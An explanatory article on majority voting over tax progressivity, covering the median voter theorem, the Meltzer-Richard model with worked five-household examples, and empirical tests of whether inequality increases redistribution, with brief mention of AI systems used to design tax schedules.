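# The political economy of voting over tax progressivity

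## Progressive taxes, majority voting and the question of an AI designer

Most income taxes take a larger share of a high income than of a low one. In a democracy, voters decide how much larger, either directly in a referendum or through elected representatives. The political economy of voting over tax progressivity is the study of which tax wins, whether any tax can win for long, and whose interests the winning tax serves.

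Computer scientists have built AI systems that search for the best tax schedule, the rule that sets the tax owed or transfer received at every income. Someone must define "best" before the search can start. A vote is the obvious democratic way to do that, so it matters what economists and political scientists already know about votes on taxes.

An AI tax designer is an AI system that searches for the tax schedule that scores best on an objective people give it. In *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), a program sets tax rates for a simulated economy, simulated workers adjust to them, and the program learns which rates raise its score. Zheng, Trott and colleagues wrote that the designer "is free to choose any policy objective", and they ran the system with two different ones. The choice matters because the ranking of the resulting taxes depends on the measure of welfare,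 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Tax offices also use AI to enforce existing taxes, which leaves the tax schedule unchanged. One example is the Indonesian dashboard for tracking rich taxpayers' assets, described in The Jakarta Post's *Government turns to AI to track wealthy taxpayers and their assets* (2026).

### Marginal rates, average rates and progressivity

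The average tax rate is total tax divided by total income. The marginal tax rate is the tax rate on the next unit of income. In an example from the Tax Policy Center's *What is the difference between marginal and average tax rates?*, a household earns $100,000 and pays $15,000 in tax, so its average rate is 15%. If it earned another $10,000 and paid another $3,030 in payroll and income tax, its marginal rate would be 30.3%. The average rate measures the overall tax burden, while the marginal rate determines how much of any extra income the household keeps. CBPP's *Marginal and Average Tax Rates* warns that people who confuse the two can come to believe taxes are much higher than they are. This mistake could mislead them when they vote.

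A tax is progressive if its average rate rises with income. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, uses this definition in its work on labour taxes. A heavier tax is not necessarily more progressive. According to the OECD's *Overview* of wage taxation in 2025, income tax and employee social contributions took 39.5% of the pay of a single, childless worker on the average wage in Belgium, and 13.2% in Mexico. These figures show that Belgium taxes such a worker more heavily, but comparing the progressivity of the two countries' taxes also requires the average rates at other incomes.

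A progressive schedule can also raise someone's average tax rate without a vote. Korea and Poland did not change the rules of their income tax schedules in 2025, but income tax rose as a share of the cost of employing an average worker. Wages had risen, so a larger share of them was above the tax-free amounts.

If the marginal rate also rises with income, the tax is "marginal-rate progressive". Ordinary income taxes with brackets work this way, with one rate on the first slice of income and a higher rate on the next. But a tax can be progressive without rising marginal rates, and much of the theory of voting on taxes relies on such a tax.

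That tax is the linear tax: one flat rate on all income, with the revenue paid back as an equal transfer to everyone. Call the rate *t*, a household's income *y* and the mean income *m*. The household pays *t* × *y*. Revenue per household is *t* × *m*, and since the government hands all of it back in equal parts, the household also receives *t* × *m*. So:

net tax = *t* × (*y* − *m*)

average rate = net tax ÷ *y* = *t* × (1 − *m*/*y*)

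The marginal rate is *t* for everybody. The average rate is negative for a household below the mean income, zero at the mean, and rises towards *t* as income grows but never reaches it. A flat rate with an equal transfer is therefore progressive in average rates if one subtracts the transfer from the tax. The OECD does this in its "net" average rates, which count cash benefits as negative taxes. Politicians who campaign for a "flat tax" usually mean a single rate with no equal payment to every citizen. A single rate on all income, with no transfer or exemption, is proportional rather than progressive.

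An example with five households illustrates this and recurs in most of the later sections. Their yearly incomes are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 thousand, so the mean is 60 thousand and the median is 40 thousand. The median is deliberately below the mean, to match actual distributions. *The Political Economy of Redistribution Policy* (Bellani and Ursprung, 2016), a survey of the field, starts from the observation that a few large fortunes pull up the mean of income and wealth, leaving more than half of voters below it.

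The table applies two taxes to the five households. The first is a linear tax of 30%. The second charges 25% on the first 100 thousand of income and 55% on anything above. Each raises 90 thousand, which funds a transfer of 18 thousand to every household. Net tax is in thousands, and a minus sign means the household receives more than it pays.

| Income | Net tax, flat 30% | Average rate | Net tax, 25% then 55% | Average rate |
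|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −12 | −60% | −13 | −65% |
| 30 | −9 | −30% | −10.5 | −35% |
| 40 | −6 | −15% | −8 | −20% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | −3 | −5% |
| 150 | 27 | 18% | 34.5 | 23% |

Both taxes are progressive, but only the second is marginal-rate progressive. The table holds incomes fixed, which is a large simplification. People may work less or report less income when they keep less of what they earn, in which case a higher rate shrinks the sum the government can share out.

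The two taxes also differ in how many decisions voters must make, which matters a great deal for whether a vote can settle the question at all. With a linear tax, voters choose only the rate *t*, and the budget then determines the transfer. With the bracketed tax, they must choose a lower rate, an upper rate and the income at which the upper rate starts. Real schedules require more decisions than that.

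### Majority voting and the median voter

When a group votes on several options two at a time, an option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. There can be at most one, because if two options each beat all the others, each would have to beat the other (Vlek, *Duncan Black*, lecture slides). There may also be none, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

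A Condorcet winner has democratic appeal because, for any proposed alternative, more people oppose the change than support it. It is also stable in practice, since no alternative can win a majority against it.

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the best-known condition that guarantees such a winner. The options must lie along a line, and each voter must have a favourite point on the line and like options less the further they lie to either side of it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a voter likes each option has one peak.

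Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, must agree on one flat tax rate. Ana's favourite is 10%, Ben's is 25% and Carla's is 50%, and all three have single-peaked preferences. Ben and Carla prefer 25% to any lower rate, and Ana and Ben prefer it to any higher rate. So 25% beats every other rate in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Ben is the decisive voter, the one whose preferred policy wins.

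How far the other two favourites lie from 25% makes no difference. If Carla's favourite were 90%, the winner would still be 25%, although the average of the three favourites would rise from about 28% to about 42%. For the same reason, Carla gains nothing by exaggerating if the group collects favourites and adopts the middle one. She could change the result only by claiming a favourite below 25%, which would move the rate further from what she wants. The argument also holds whether Ben prefers 10% or 50%, which single-peakedness leaves open because those rates lie on opposite sides of his favourite.

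A forum post, *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, reproduces the set-up of Black's general argument. A committee has *n* members, where *n* is odd, and their favourite options are lined up from left to right. The median favourite is number (*n* + 1)/2 in the line. If someone proposes an option to its left, the median voter and everyone to the right of the median voter prefer the median option, because the proposal lies further from each of their favourites in the same direction. These (*n* + 1)/2 people are a majority, so the proposal fails. A proposal to the right fails by the same argument with left and right swapped. So when all voters have single-peaked preferences over options on one line, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative, which is the median voter theorem.

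The theorem is logically valid, but several of its conditions may not hold in a real vote on taxes.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, stress that Black's conclusion does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. A bracketed tax schedule has several dimensions, whereas a linear tax has only one. Bellani and Ursprung treat the restriction to a flat rate and an equal transfer as the simplest rule that gives a vote on redistribution a stable outcome, and they think of it as a constitutional provision fixed before voting begins.

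Even when a policy varies along only one dimension, voters' preferences need not have a single peak. A parent might be content with high taxes and good state schools, and almost as content with low taxes and money left over for a private school, but dislike the middle, where taxes are substantial and the state school is still not good enough to use. Bellani and Ursprung cite a model of publicly provided education in which preferences over the tax rate are not single-peaked for this reason.

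Black also wrote that he would not ask where the motions come from. He assumed that the proposals already exist and that each can be put to a vote against every other. In a legislature, somebody decides which bill comes to the floor, and a proposal that nobody puts to a vote cannot win, however many people would have preferred it.

Last, the median in the theorem is the median *favourite* tax rate, while much writing on taxes refers to the voter with the median income, the household with 40 thousand in the example. That household has the median favourite only if voters want higher rates the poorer they are, and if the people who vote have the same median income as the people who pay the tax. Neither condition is part of Black's theorem. Establishing the first requires a model of what each household stands to gain from a tax, while the second depends on turnout and who has the right to vote.

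### Social welfare and the weights in it

Economists who ask which tax is best, as opposed to which would win, usually answer with a social welfare function. This is a formula that ranks policies by combining the wellbeing of all members of society. A common form is a weighted sum:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u* is a person's wellbeing under the policy and *w* is that person's welfare weight, which is how much one more unit of their wellbeing adds to the total. The best policy is the one with the highest *W*. An AI tax designer can use a formula like this as its score. For example, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets each simulated worker's weight at one divided by the worker's income before tax. Under this rule, a unit of wellbeing for the household on 20 thousand would count seven and a half times as much as a unit for the household on 150 thousand.

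Such a formula can reflect concern for the poor in two ways. It can give more weight to their wellbeing, which is a moral judgement. It can also account for how money affects wellbeing. If an extra thousand does more for a poor household than for a rich one, even equal weights favour some redistribution. Whether it does seems to be a question of fact, though a hard one to measure.

A majority vote and a welfare function can rank the same proposal differently. Suppose a proposal takes 4 thousand from the poorest of the five households and gives 1 thousand to each of the other four. If everyone votes for their own income, it passes by four votes to one. Under the weights of Karten and colleagues, and assuming wellbeing rises one for one with income, the poorest household's loss counts for 4/20, or 0.2. The four gains count for 1/30 + 1/40 + 1/60 + 1/150, or about 0.08, so welfare falls. With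 equal weights, the gains and the loss would cancel, leaving welfare unchanged.

The ballots record only which of two options each household prefers, so a loss of 4 thousand counts as much as a gain of 1 thousand. The welfare function takes the sizes of gains and losses into account, but someone must first choose how much weight to give each person's wellbeing, and data on incomes or behaviour cannot show what those weights should be.

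## The median-voter model of a flat tax with an equal transfer

Suppose households vote only on the rate of a linear tax, and each wants the rate that leaves it with the most income. If the tax doesn't affect pre-tax incomes, each additional percentage point costs a household 1% of its own income and gives it a transfer of 1% of the mean income. Households below the mean therefore want a rate of 100%, and those above it want zero. In the five-household example, the household on 60 thousand is indifferent because it has the same income at any rate. The households on 20, 30 and 40 thousand outvote the household on 150 thousand, and all five end up with 60 thousand.

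No democracy uses taxes to equalise incomes completely. Snyder (1985) called such a result empirically implausible, and Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, complained that the idea "explains too much", since nothing stops the majority from equalising incomes. People did fear this outcome, though. Lind (2005), in *Why is there so little redistribution?*, quotes John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1861 that only taxpayers should elect the assembly that votes on taxes, because the others have "every motive to be lavish and none to economise". The calculation leaves out the effect of the tax on how much people work.

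Three papers built the model that takes this into account, often called the Romer–Meltzer–Richard model. Romer (1975), in *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax*, studied a linear tax in an economy where people choose how much to work. He took government spending as fixed and looked for conditions under which preferences over the tax rate have a single peak. Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, showed that the voter with the median income is decisive under weaker conditions. Meltzer and Richard then let the government pay out all its revenue as transfers, so the vote on the tax rate also settles the size of government, and asked what makes the winning rate rise or fall.

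### The favourite tax rate

Lind sets out a short version that leaves out the decision to work and keeps only its cost. The tax still takes *t* × *y* from a household with income *y*, but the transfer is smaller than *t* × *m*, where *m* is mean income, because some of the money is lost. A convenient assumption is that the loss equals *t*²/2 of mean income. That is 0.5% of mean income at a tax rate of 10%, and 12.5% at a rate of 50%. A household then ends up with:

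income after tax and transfer = (1 − *t*) × *y* + (*t* − *t*²/2) × *m*

When the rate goes up slightly, this changes by −*y* + (1 − *t*) × *m* per unit of *t*. The first term is what the household pays, and the second is what it gains from the larger transfer. At a rate near zero, each extra point of tax adds nearly 1% of mean income to the transfer, but at a rate of 50% it adds only half as much. A household below the mean wants the rate to rise until the cost and the gain are equal, which happens when (1 − *t*) × *m* = *y*. So:

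favourite rate = 1 − *y*/*m* if *y* is below *m*, and zero otherwise

Even the first percentage point of tax costs a household with above-mean income more than it adds to the household's transfer. For every household, each further point adds steadily less to the transfer but costs the same in tax, so preferences are single-peaked and Black's theorem applies.

The median household earns 40 thousand, and its preferred tax rate is 1 − 40/60, or one third. At that rate it keeps 26.7 thousand of its income and receives a transfer of (1/3 − 1/18) × 60, about 16.7 thousand, for a total of about 43.3 thousand. The table shows what each household would have at three rates, in thousands.

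| Income | Favourite rate | Left at 0% | Left at 33.3% | Left at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 20 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 30 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 33.3% | 40 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 0% | 60 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| 150 | 0% | 150 | 116.7 | 97.5 |

A tax rate of one third defeats every other rate, as Black's theorem implies. The three poorest households vote for it over any lower rate, including zero, and the three richest vote for it over any higher rate, such as 50%.

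Four of the five households would still prefer a different rate. Meltzer and Richard used this to explain how a tax that nearly everybody criticises can stay in place for years, since the critics disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

The formula also gives the model's best-known prediction, that the winning rate rises when mean income moves further above median income. If the richest household earned 250 thousand instead of 150, the mean would be 80 thousand, and the household on 40 would want a rate of 50%. But not every increase in inequality raises the winning rate. If 5 thousand of income moved from the poorest household to the one on 30, the bottom two would have 15 and 35 thousand. The poorest household would be worse off, but the mean, the median and therefore the winning rate would stay the same.

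The numbers depend on the assumed loss. With a loss of *t*²/2, the transfer keeps growing until the tax rate reaches 100%, where it equals half of mean income. People are unlikely to keep earning so much if they keep none of it, so the formula is better for showing how the vote works than for predicting tax rates.

### When people choose how much to work

Meltzer and Richard derived the loss from people's decisions about work. In their model, people have the same tastes and the same amount of time to divide between work and leisure, and differ only in how much they can earn per unit of time. Some people with low earning power live on the transfer and do not work. A higher tax rate takes a larger share of each income but also lowers mean income, because people work less and more of them stop working.

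The decisive voter takes this into account, and wants the rate at which:

*m* + *t* × (d*m*/d*t*) = *y*

Here d*m*/d*t* is the change in mean income as the rate rises, which is negative. The left side is the gain in the transfer from a slightly higher rate, and the right side is the cost to the voter. This is the same rule as in the short version, where the gain was (1 − *t*) × *m*. Even a decisive voter who did not work would choose a rate below 100%, because the transfer depends on other people continuing to earn.

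The same condition can be written in terms of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *R* be mean income divided by the decisive voter's income. Let *a* be the elasticity of mean income with respect to the transfer, which is negative or zero, and *b* its elasticity with respect to the share of pay that people keep. Then:

*t* = (*R* − 1 + *a*) / (*R* − 1 + *a* + *R* × *b*)

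In the five-household example, *R* is 60/40, or 1.5. If the transfer has no effect on work (*a* = 0), the winning tax rate is 57% when *b* is 0.25, 40% when *b* is 0.5, and 25% when *b* is 1. So two societies with the same inequality could vote for very different taxes because their workers respond differently to the tax.

If both elasticities are constant, a higher *R* always means a higher tax. Meltzer and Richard acknowledged that the conclusion is weaker when the elasticities vary, though they expected it to hold for small changes. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006), in *Fairness and Direct Democracy*, note that the prediction is usually derived from a special case in which an extra unit of income is always worth the same to a person and the burden of work grows with the square of the effort, so that *a* is zero and *b* is 1. The prediction that more inequality leads to higher taxes therefore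 requires both a self-interested median voter and some regularity in how people respond to taxes.

### Decisive voters without single peaks

Once people choose how much to work, their preferences over tax rates may no longer have a single peak. A worker might dislike a rise in the tax rate from 20% to 30% because it costs her more in tax than it adds to her transfer. But at 60% she might stop working, and she would then gain from any further rise that increased the transfer. She could therefore prefer both low and high rates to those in the middle. Brett and Weymark (2014), in *Citizen Candidates and Voting Over Incentive-Compatible Nonlinear Income Tax Schedules*, point out that Itsumi, and Romer a year later, needed quite restrictive assumptions to rule out such cases even for linear taxes.

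Roberts found a way around the problem. His condition is that the tax does not change the ranking of incomes, so that if one person earns more than another under one linear tax, the first does not earn less than the second under any other. The reason this is enough is easiest to see with fixed incomes. Compare two linear taxes, one with a higher rate and a higher transfer. A household's gain from choosing the higher tax is:

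gain = extra transfer − extra rate × *y*

The higher tax gives everyone the same extra transfer, but its cost grows with income. Everyone below a single break-even income therefore prefers the higher tax, and everyone above it prefers the lower one. When the rate in the table rises from one third to one half, an increase of one sixth, the transfer rises by 5.83 thousand, so the break-even income is 35 thousand. The households with incomes of 20 and 30 thousand want the higher tax, and the other three want the lower one.

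Whichever tax the median household prefers, either everyone poorer or everyone richer agrees, and together with the median household they form a majority. This argument does not require single-peaked preferences. The break-even argument still holds when people adjust how much they work, as long as incomes keep their ranking. Meltzer and Richard showed that incomes do so in their model if people consume more when they become richer.

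Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, later showed that Roberts's condition and several others imply, or are equivalent to, a general condition called single crossing. Under this condition, the preference between any two options switches at most once from the poorest voter to the richest.

An example from Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, shows how single-crossing differs from single-peakedness. Three voters rank three options, which could be a low, a middle and a high tax rate. The richest voter ranks them low, middle, high. The median voter ranks them low, high, middle, and the poorest ranks them high, middle, low. These preferences cannot be single-peaked on any ordering of the options, because each option is somebody's last choice and single-peaked voters never rank the middle one last. Yet the low rate, the median voter's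 favourite, beats each of the others by two votes to one. Saporiti also proved that, as with single peaks, voters gain nothing by misreporting their favourites when the group adopts the median one.

Single crossing is still a substantial assumption. It follows naturally if people differ in only one respect, such as earning power. If they also differ in how much they value free time, a high tax might lead a well-paid person to cut her hours and earn less than a lower-paid colleague who keeps working. Roberts's condition would then fail, and there might be no decisive voter.

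### Five premises

The model needs these assumptions about voters and votes, in addition to those about work:

1. The tax has one parameter, its rate.
2. Everyone votes.
3. People vote for whatever is best for their own income (or, in the version with work, their own consumption and leisure).
4. People's beliefs about the tax are right.
5. Voters can compare every rate with every other in a free pairwise vote.

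Premise 1 is plainly false of income taxes, which have brackets, allowances and credits. Meltzer and Richard partly defended it by citing research which found that the American tax rate was approximately constant across incomes, and other research which found that most redistribution in the United States and Britain came from transfers. A flat rate with a transfer could then approximate the whole system fairly well, at least as it was around 1980. But the premise also leaves voters no choice over what to tax. Carroll, Dolmas and Young (2018), in *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, simulated votes on several flat taxes at once. The majority chose no tax on wages, taxes on both capital income and consumption, and generally low transfers. The outcome is quite different when only wages can be taxed.

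The history of voting rights bears on premise 2. If only the three richest of the five households could vote, the household on 60 thousand would be decisive and the tax rate would be zero. Lind charts social spending in 20 countries, where it rose from close to zero in 1880 to between 15% and 35% of national income by the end of the twentieth century, while many poorer people gained the vote. The chart is consistent with the model but does not confirm it, because a lot else changed in that time. Even under universal suffrage, turnout differs between groups, and some people who receive transfers have no vote. Bellani and Ursprung give the example of poor immigrants, who add to the cost of a transfer without changing the median voter's income.

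Dhami and al-Nowaihi describe a laboratory vote by Tyran and Sausgruber (2006) in which some rich participants supported transfers to the poor at their own expense, which is evidence against premise 3. The model may still work if voters care partly about their own wellbeing and partly about the average wellbeing in society, a case Lind considers. The second part is the same for everyone, so the voter with the median income stays decisive, though the tax rate she wants may change. Self-interested voters may also look beyond this year's income. Bellani and Ursprung discuss models in which poor voters oppose a lasting tax because they or their children may become rich.

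Premise 4 is demanding because it requires voters to know the mean income and how much a higher tax would reduce it. If the household on 40 thousand believed that the mean was 50 thousand rather than 60, it would want a rate of 20% instead of 33%. Meltzer and Richard answered doubts about voters' knowledge by arguing that people can notice that government and taxes have grown without knowing the details. That seems true, but noticing that taxes have risen is much easier than predicting how another rise would affect how much other people work. The confusion of marginal with average rates suggests that voters make mistakes on simpler questions too.

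As for premise 5, direct votes on policy are common in some places. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite figures from 2005 according to which 70% of Americans lived in a state or city that allowed them. But voters in such a ballot usually choose only between one proposal and the existing law. In most countries, voters choose between parties instead. If two parties competed only over the tax rate, both would have reason to propose the median voter's favourite rate. Actual parties take positions on many issues, so people may vote for a party whose tax policy they dislike.

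### The size of redistribution and the shape of the tax

The model explains how much a democracy redistributes once the form of the tax is settled. It cannot explain why marginal rates rise with income, because it assumes that every household faces the same rate. Kramer and Snyder observe that all advanced democracies have adopted income taxes with considerable progression in marginal rates, so this is a large gap. Theorists accept it mainly for convenience, because the median-voter theorem generally fails when there are more parameters to choose.

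The winning tax may not be progressive in average rates. *Borda optimal taxation of labour income* (2022) lists this among the findings on majority votes over linear taxes. It can happen when the government must fund other spending before it pays any transfer. Suppose public services cost 20 thousand per household at every tax rate. The median household, on 40 thousand, still prefers a tax rate of one third because the cost of services doesn't depend on the rate. But the tax raises only 16.7 thousand per household after the loss, so every household must also pay a fixed charge of 3.3 thousand. The poorest household then pays 50% of its income and the richest about 36%. The median voter accepts this because a higher rate would cost her more than she would save on the fixed charge.

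A single rate also cannot describe reforms that treat different incomes differently. *Politics and Income Taxes* reports that over the last 50 years in the United States, top marginal rates fell sharply, a tax credit for low earners expanded, and the tax became more progressive in the middle of the income distribution. No change in *t* could produce all three.

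## Does more inequality lead to more redistribution?

In the median-voter model, the winning tax rate rises with the ratio of mean to median income. If democracies work this way, places and periods with a higher ratio should redistribute more, other things being equal.

Sweden and the United States fit poorly with the prediction that more inequality leads to more redistribution. *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution* (Milanovic 2000) compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one household has all of it. In the 1990s both countries had a Gini slightly above 50 before taxes and transfers, but afterwards it was 26 in Sweden and 42 in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether the prediction holds in general. Tests on larger samples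 have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measured inequality and redistribution in different ways.

### What to measure

Market income is what a household receives from work, property and private sources, and disposable income is what it has after direct taxes and cash transfers. The model is about market income, because voters decide how much to redistribute before the redistribution happens. Early researchers often had data only on disposable income. This biases the test against the model, because redistribution itself makes disposable incomes more equal, so high redistribution will tend to appear alongside low inequality.

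Redistribution is also hard to measure. Many researchers used social spending as a share of national income, but a government can tax and pay the same people. If a household earning 60 thousand pays another 5 thousand in tax and gets 5 thousand back in child benefit, spending rises but nobody becomes richer or poorer. Milanovic therefore preferred to measure how much poorer groups' incomes rise after taxes and transfers.

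Pensions distort that measure too. A retired teacher who lives on a state pension has a market income of about zero, so she appears in the data as a very poor person receiving a large transfer. Yet she may have paid for much of the pension through contributions during her career. If she had saved in a private scheme instead, the same payments would count as market income. Milanovic calculated that taxes and transfers lowered the Gini by 14.1 points on average in his sample, but by only 7.6 points if public pensions counted as market income. So pensions made up nearly half of the measured redistribution. Sweden in 1992 had the largest reduction, 24.9 points. With pensions counted as market income, no country exceeded Ireland's 15.5, so at least 9 points of the Swedish figure came from pensions.

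Researchers also tend to use the Gini in place of the ratio of mean to median income. Luebker (2018), in *Redistribution*, defends this by arguing that the two rise together if incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a standard approximation in which the logarithm of income has a bell-shaped curve. But one can still change without the other in a particular case. Moving 5 thousand from the poorest of the five households to the next poorest raises the Gini from 38.7 to 39.3 but leaves the winning tax unchanged.

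Researchers can compare countries with each other or follow each country over time. Lasting differences in culture, institutions and how people respond to taxes can bias comparisons between countries. Following each country over time removes the differences that stay constant, but inequality usually changes slowly, which leaves less variation to study.

### Tests with spending and tax rates

Meltzer and Richard tested their model on American earnings data in 1983 and reported support for it. Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, object that earnings data leave out income from capital and ignore how earners combine into households. For example, a low-paid worker married to a surgeon may gain little from a higher tax.

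Perotti published the most detailed of the early cross-country tests in 1996. He measured equality by the share of disposable income that went to the third and fourth fifths of the population, and compared it with marginal tax rates and several kinds of public spending. According to Milanovic, Perotti found no significant relationship with the marginal tax rate, even among democracies alone. More unequal democracies did spend significantly more on social security and welfare, but not on health and housing or on education. Because Perotti used disposable income, his results are weak evidence against the model. The result for social security and welfare is also weak evidence for the model, since pensions are a large part of social security.

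Comparing American states avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries, because the states share a federal government and much of their legal system. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, adapted the Meltzer–Richard model to state governments and tested it on data from 1979 to 1991. They found little evidence that states with greater inequality devoted a larger percentage of income to redistribution, and several changes of specification and estimation method did not alter the result. However, high earners can move to another state, and the federal government does much of the redistribution, so a state's voters may have less room to act on their preferences than the model assumes.

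### Household surveys and a mechanical correlation

Milanovic had better data than his predecessors. He used 79 national household surveys that recorded incomes both before and after taxes and transfers. The surveys came from 24 countries, almost all of them democracies at the time. He found that countries with more unequal market incomes redistributed more to the poor. This held when he controlled for the share of elderly people and for pensions.

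If the median household sets the tax for its own benefit, as the model assumes, it should gain more when inequality is higher. In the five-household example, the winning tax gives the household earning 40 thousand an extra 3.3 thousand. If the richest household earned 250 thousand instead of 150 thousand, the gain would be 10 thousand. Milanovic found this pattern for middle-income groups, but it almost disappeared when he excluded pensions. His data therefore support a link between inequality and redistribution much more strongly than they support the claim that the median voter causes it.

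The link between inequality and redistribution may not even involve a political choice. A progressive tax takes more from the rich when they earn more, even if the law doesn't change. Lind argued in 2005 that this creates an automatic correlation between the market Gini and Milanovic's measure of redistribution. The table shows how large the effect can be for the five households. It applies the two taxes from the opening section to the original incomes and to incomes in which the richest household earns 250 thousand, assuming that other behaviour stays fixed and all revenue is paid back in equal transfers.

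| Tax | Richest income | Gini before | Gini after | Fall in points | Fall as share of Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 30% | 150 | 38.7 | 27.1 | 11.6 | 30% |
| Flat 30% | 250 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 30% |
| 25% then 55% | 150 | 38.7 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 35% |
| 25% then 55% | 250 | 49.0 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 43% |

Under the flat tax, redistribution measured in Gini points rises by a quarter even though nobody has voted. The proportional fall in the Gini stays at 30%, because the tax shrinks every income gap between two households by the tax rate. Luebker (2012), in *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty*, argued that the model is about this relative measure. But using it removes the automatic rise only for a flat tax. Under the bracketed tax, all of the richest household's extra income falls in the 55% bracket, and the relative measure rises from 35% to 43%.

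Unemployment can have a similar effect. When people lose their jobs, market incomes become more unequal and existing benefits pay out more. A test needs to separate this increase in payments from a decision to make the benefits more generous.

### The negative result of 2025

Machtei, Huber and Stephens (2025), in *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard*, used a much larger dataset of 589 country-years (one country in one year) from affluent democracies between 1963 and 2019. They covered only working-age people and used the Meltzer-Richard model's measure of inequality, the ratio of mean to median income. They found that a higher ratio went with significantly less redistribution.

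*Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens, 2023), a working-paper version by the same team, addresses several of the older problems. It excludes every household with an elderly member, so that generous pensions do not inflate both market inequality and redistribution. It measures redistribution as the percentage fall in the Gini and controls for unemployment, employment and the share of children in single-mother households. The ratio's effect is negative with and without these controls, and in models that combine the rival theories.

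The mechanical correlation cannot explain this, since it would push the result in the positive direction. The team also measured how generous sickness and unemployment benefits were, using an index of features such as the share of pay they replace and how long they last. Governments set these rules, which do not change automatically when incomes become more unequal. A higher ratio of mean to median income again went with less generous policy.

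This is strong evidence against the claim that unequal democracies generally redistribute more, but weaker evidence that a rise in inequality causes redistribution to fall. In the working paper's data, differences between countries account for 78% of the variation in redistribution, and the team kept them in the analysis because the theories are meant to explain them. The result therefore depends heavily on comparisons among 21 countries, and the 504 country-years contain less information than 504 independent observations would. A lasting feature of a country could produce both low inequality and high redistribution. Strong unions could be one such feature, because they compress wages and also support parties that favour redistribution. Huber and colleagues found that union membership and long periods of left-wing government both went with more redistribution. But they prefer a further explanation,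 in which inequality itself reduces redistribution because the rich gain political influence as they gain income.

### One dollar, one vote

Karabarbounis (2010), in *One Dollar, One Vote*, had already developed a version of that explanation and tested it within countries. He followed 14 rich democracies from 1975 to 2001, measuring redistribution by public social spending as a share of national income. He used three measures of inequality: the earnings of a worker at the 10th percentile, in the middle and at the 90th percentile, each divided by mean earnings. He averaged the data over three-year periods and compared spending in each period with earnings in the previous one.

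His idea is that policy moves towards what a group wants when that group becomes richer relative to the mean. The rich want less redistribution than the median voter and the poor want more. So spending should fall when the rich gain ground and rise when the poor do, which is what he found. At the sample's average level of spending, about 21% of national income, a 10% increase in each ratio had these estimated effects:

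| Earnings that rise by 10% relative to the mean | Change in social spending, percentage points of national income |
|---|---|
| Near the bottom | +2.1 |
| Median | −3.1 |
| Near the top | −2.3 |

The middle row is what Meltzer and Richard would predict, since a median voter closer to the mean has less to gain from redistribution. But Karabarbounis got this result only when he included the other two ratios. Without them, the median's effect was insignificant and often had the wrong sign. He concluded that earlier researchers had missed the effect because they assumed only the median voter mattered.

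The estimate for the poor is the most informative. In the Meltzer–Richard model, the poor affect the tax only through mean income, and people generally want less redistribution as they get richer. It is therefore hard to explain why spending rises when the poor earn more if the decisive voter is fixed, but easy if extra income gives the poor more political influence. Karabarbounis supported this explanation with international survey data on 14 forms of political participation, including signing petitions, joining demonstrations and belonging to a party or union. People with higher incomes participated more on every measure, and for the three with the most data, income made the largest difference among the poor.

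Karabarbounis acknowledged other explanations. If benefits go only to people below an income limit, a richer bottom group qualifies for less, and the median voter can keep more of the revenue from a given tax. She might then want a higher tax without any shift in political power. The estimates are also somewhat fragile. The median's effect lost significance under other assumptions about the statistical errors, and the effect of the rich lost significance or changed sign when he allowed for spending to persist from one period to the next. His earnings data cover only full-time workers, and his measure of redistribution includes pensions and health care. "One dollar, one vote" is a plausible reading of his results, but they do not directly measure anyone's influence on tax law.

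### Asking people what they want

All these tests infer what the median voter wants from income data. Corneo and Neher (2015), in *Democratic redistribution and rule of the majority*, object that this confuses the claim that policy follows the median preference with the claim that the person with the median income holds that preference. Black's theorem requires only a median among preferred policies, which may depend on voters' ideas of fairness, their trust in government or their beliefs about how taxes affect the economy.

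Suppose the household on 30 thousand thinks high taxes are unfair and wants a rate of 10% rather than the 50% that would maximise its income. The five households' preferred rates are now 0%, 0%, 10%, 33.3% and 66.7%, so the winning rate under majority rule falls from 33.3% to 10%. Because incomes and the voting rule have not changed, the income model still incorrectly predicts 33.3%.

Corneo and Neher used two international surveys of public attitudes, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, to find the median preference without relying on income. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 ("Incomes should be made more equal") to 10 ("We need larger income differences as incentives"). Because these statements are about *more* equality or *larger* differences, they took an answer of 5 or 6 to mean that the person was content with the current level of redistribution. They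 found the median answer for each country and survey year.

The median respondent was content in 94 of 163 cases (58%) in democracies and 42 of 107 (39%) in non-democracies. The people who gave the median answer rarely had the median income. In the remaining 69 cases in democracies, the median respondent wanted larger income differences in 43 and more equality in 26, so democracies that missed the median preference did not always redistribute too little.

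Corneo and Neher also asked why democracies missed the median preference on redistribution. They found an explanation in how elections bundle redistribution with other issues, such as immigration or abortion, but not in differences between likely voters and likely non-voters. Parties that compete for people with middling views on those other issues may adopt the tax policy that these people prefer. The gap between these people's views on redistribution and the overall median strongly predicted whether policy missed the median preference.

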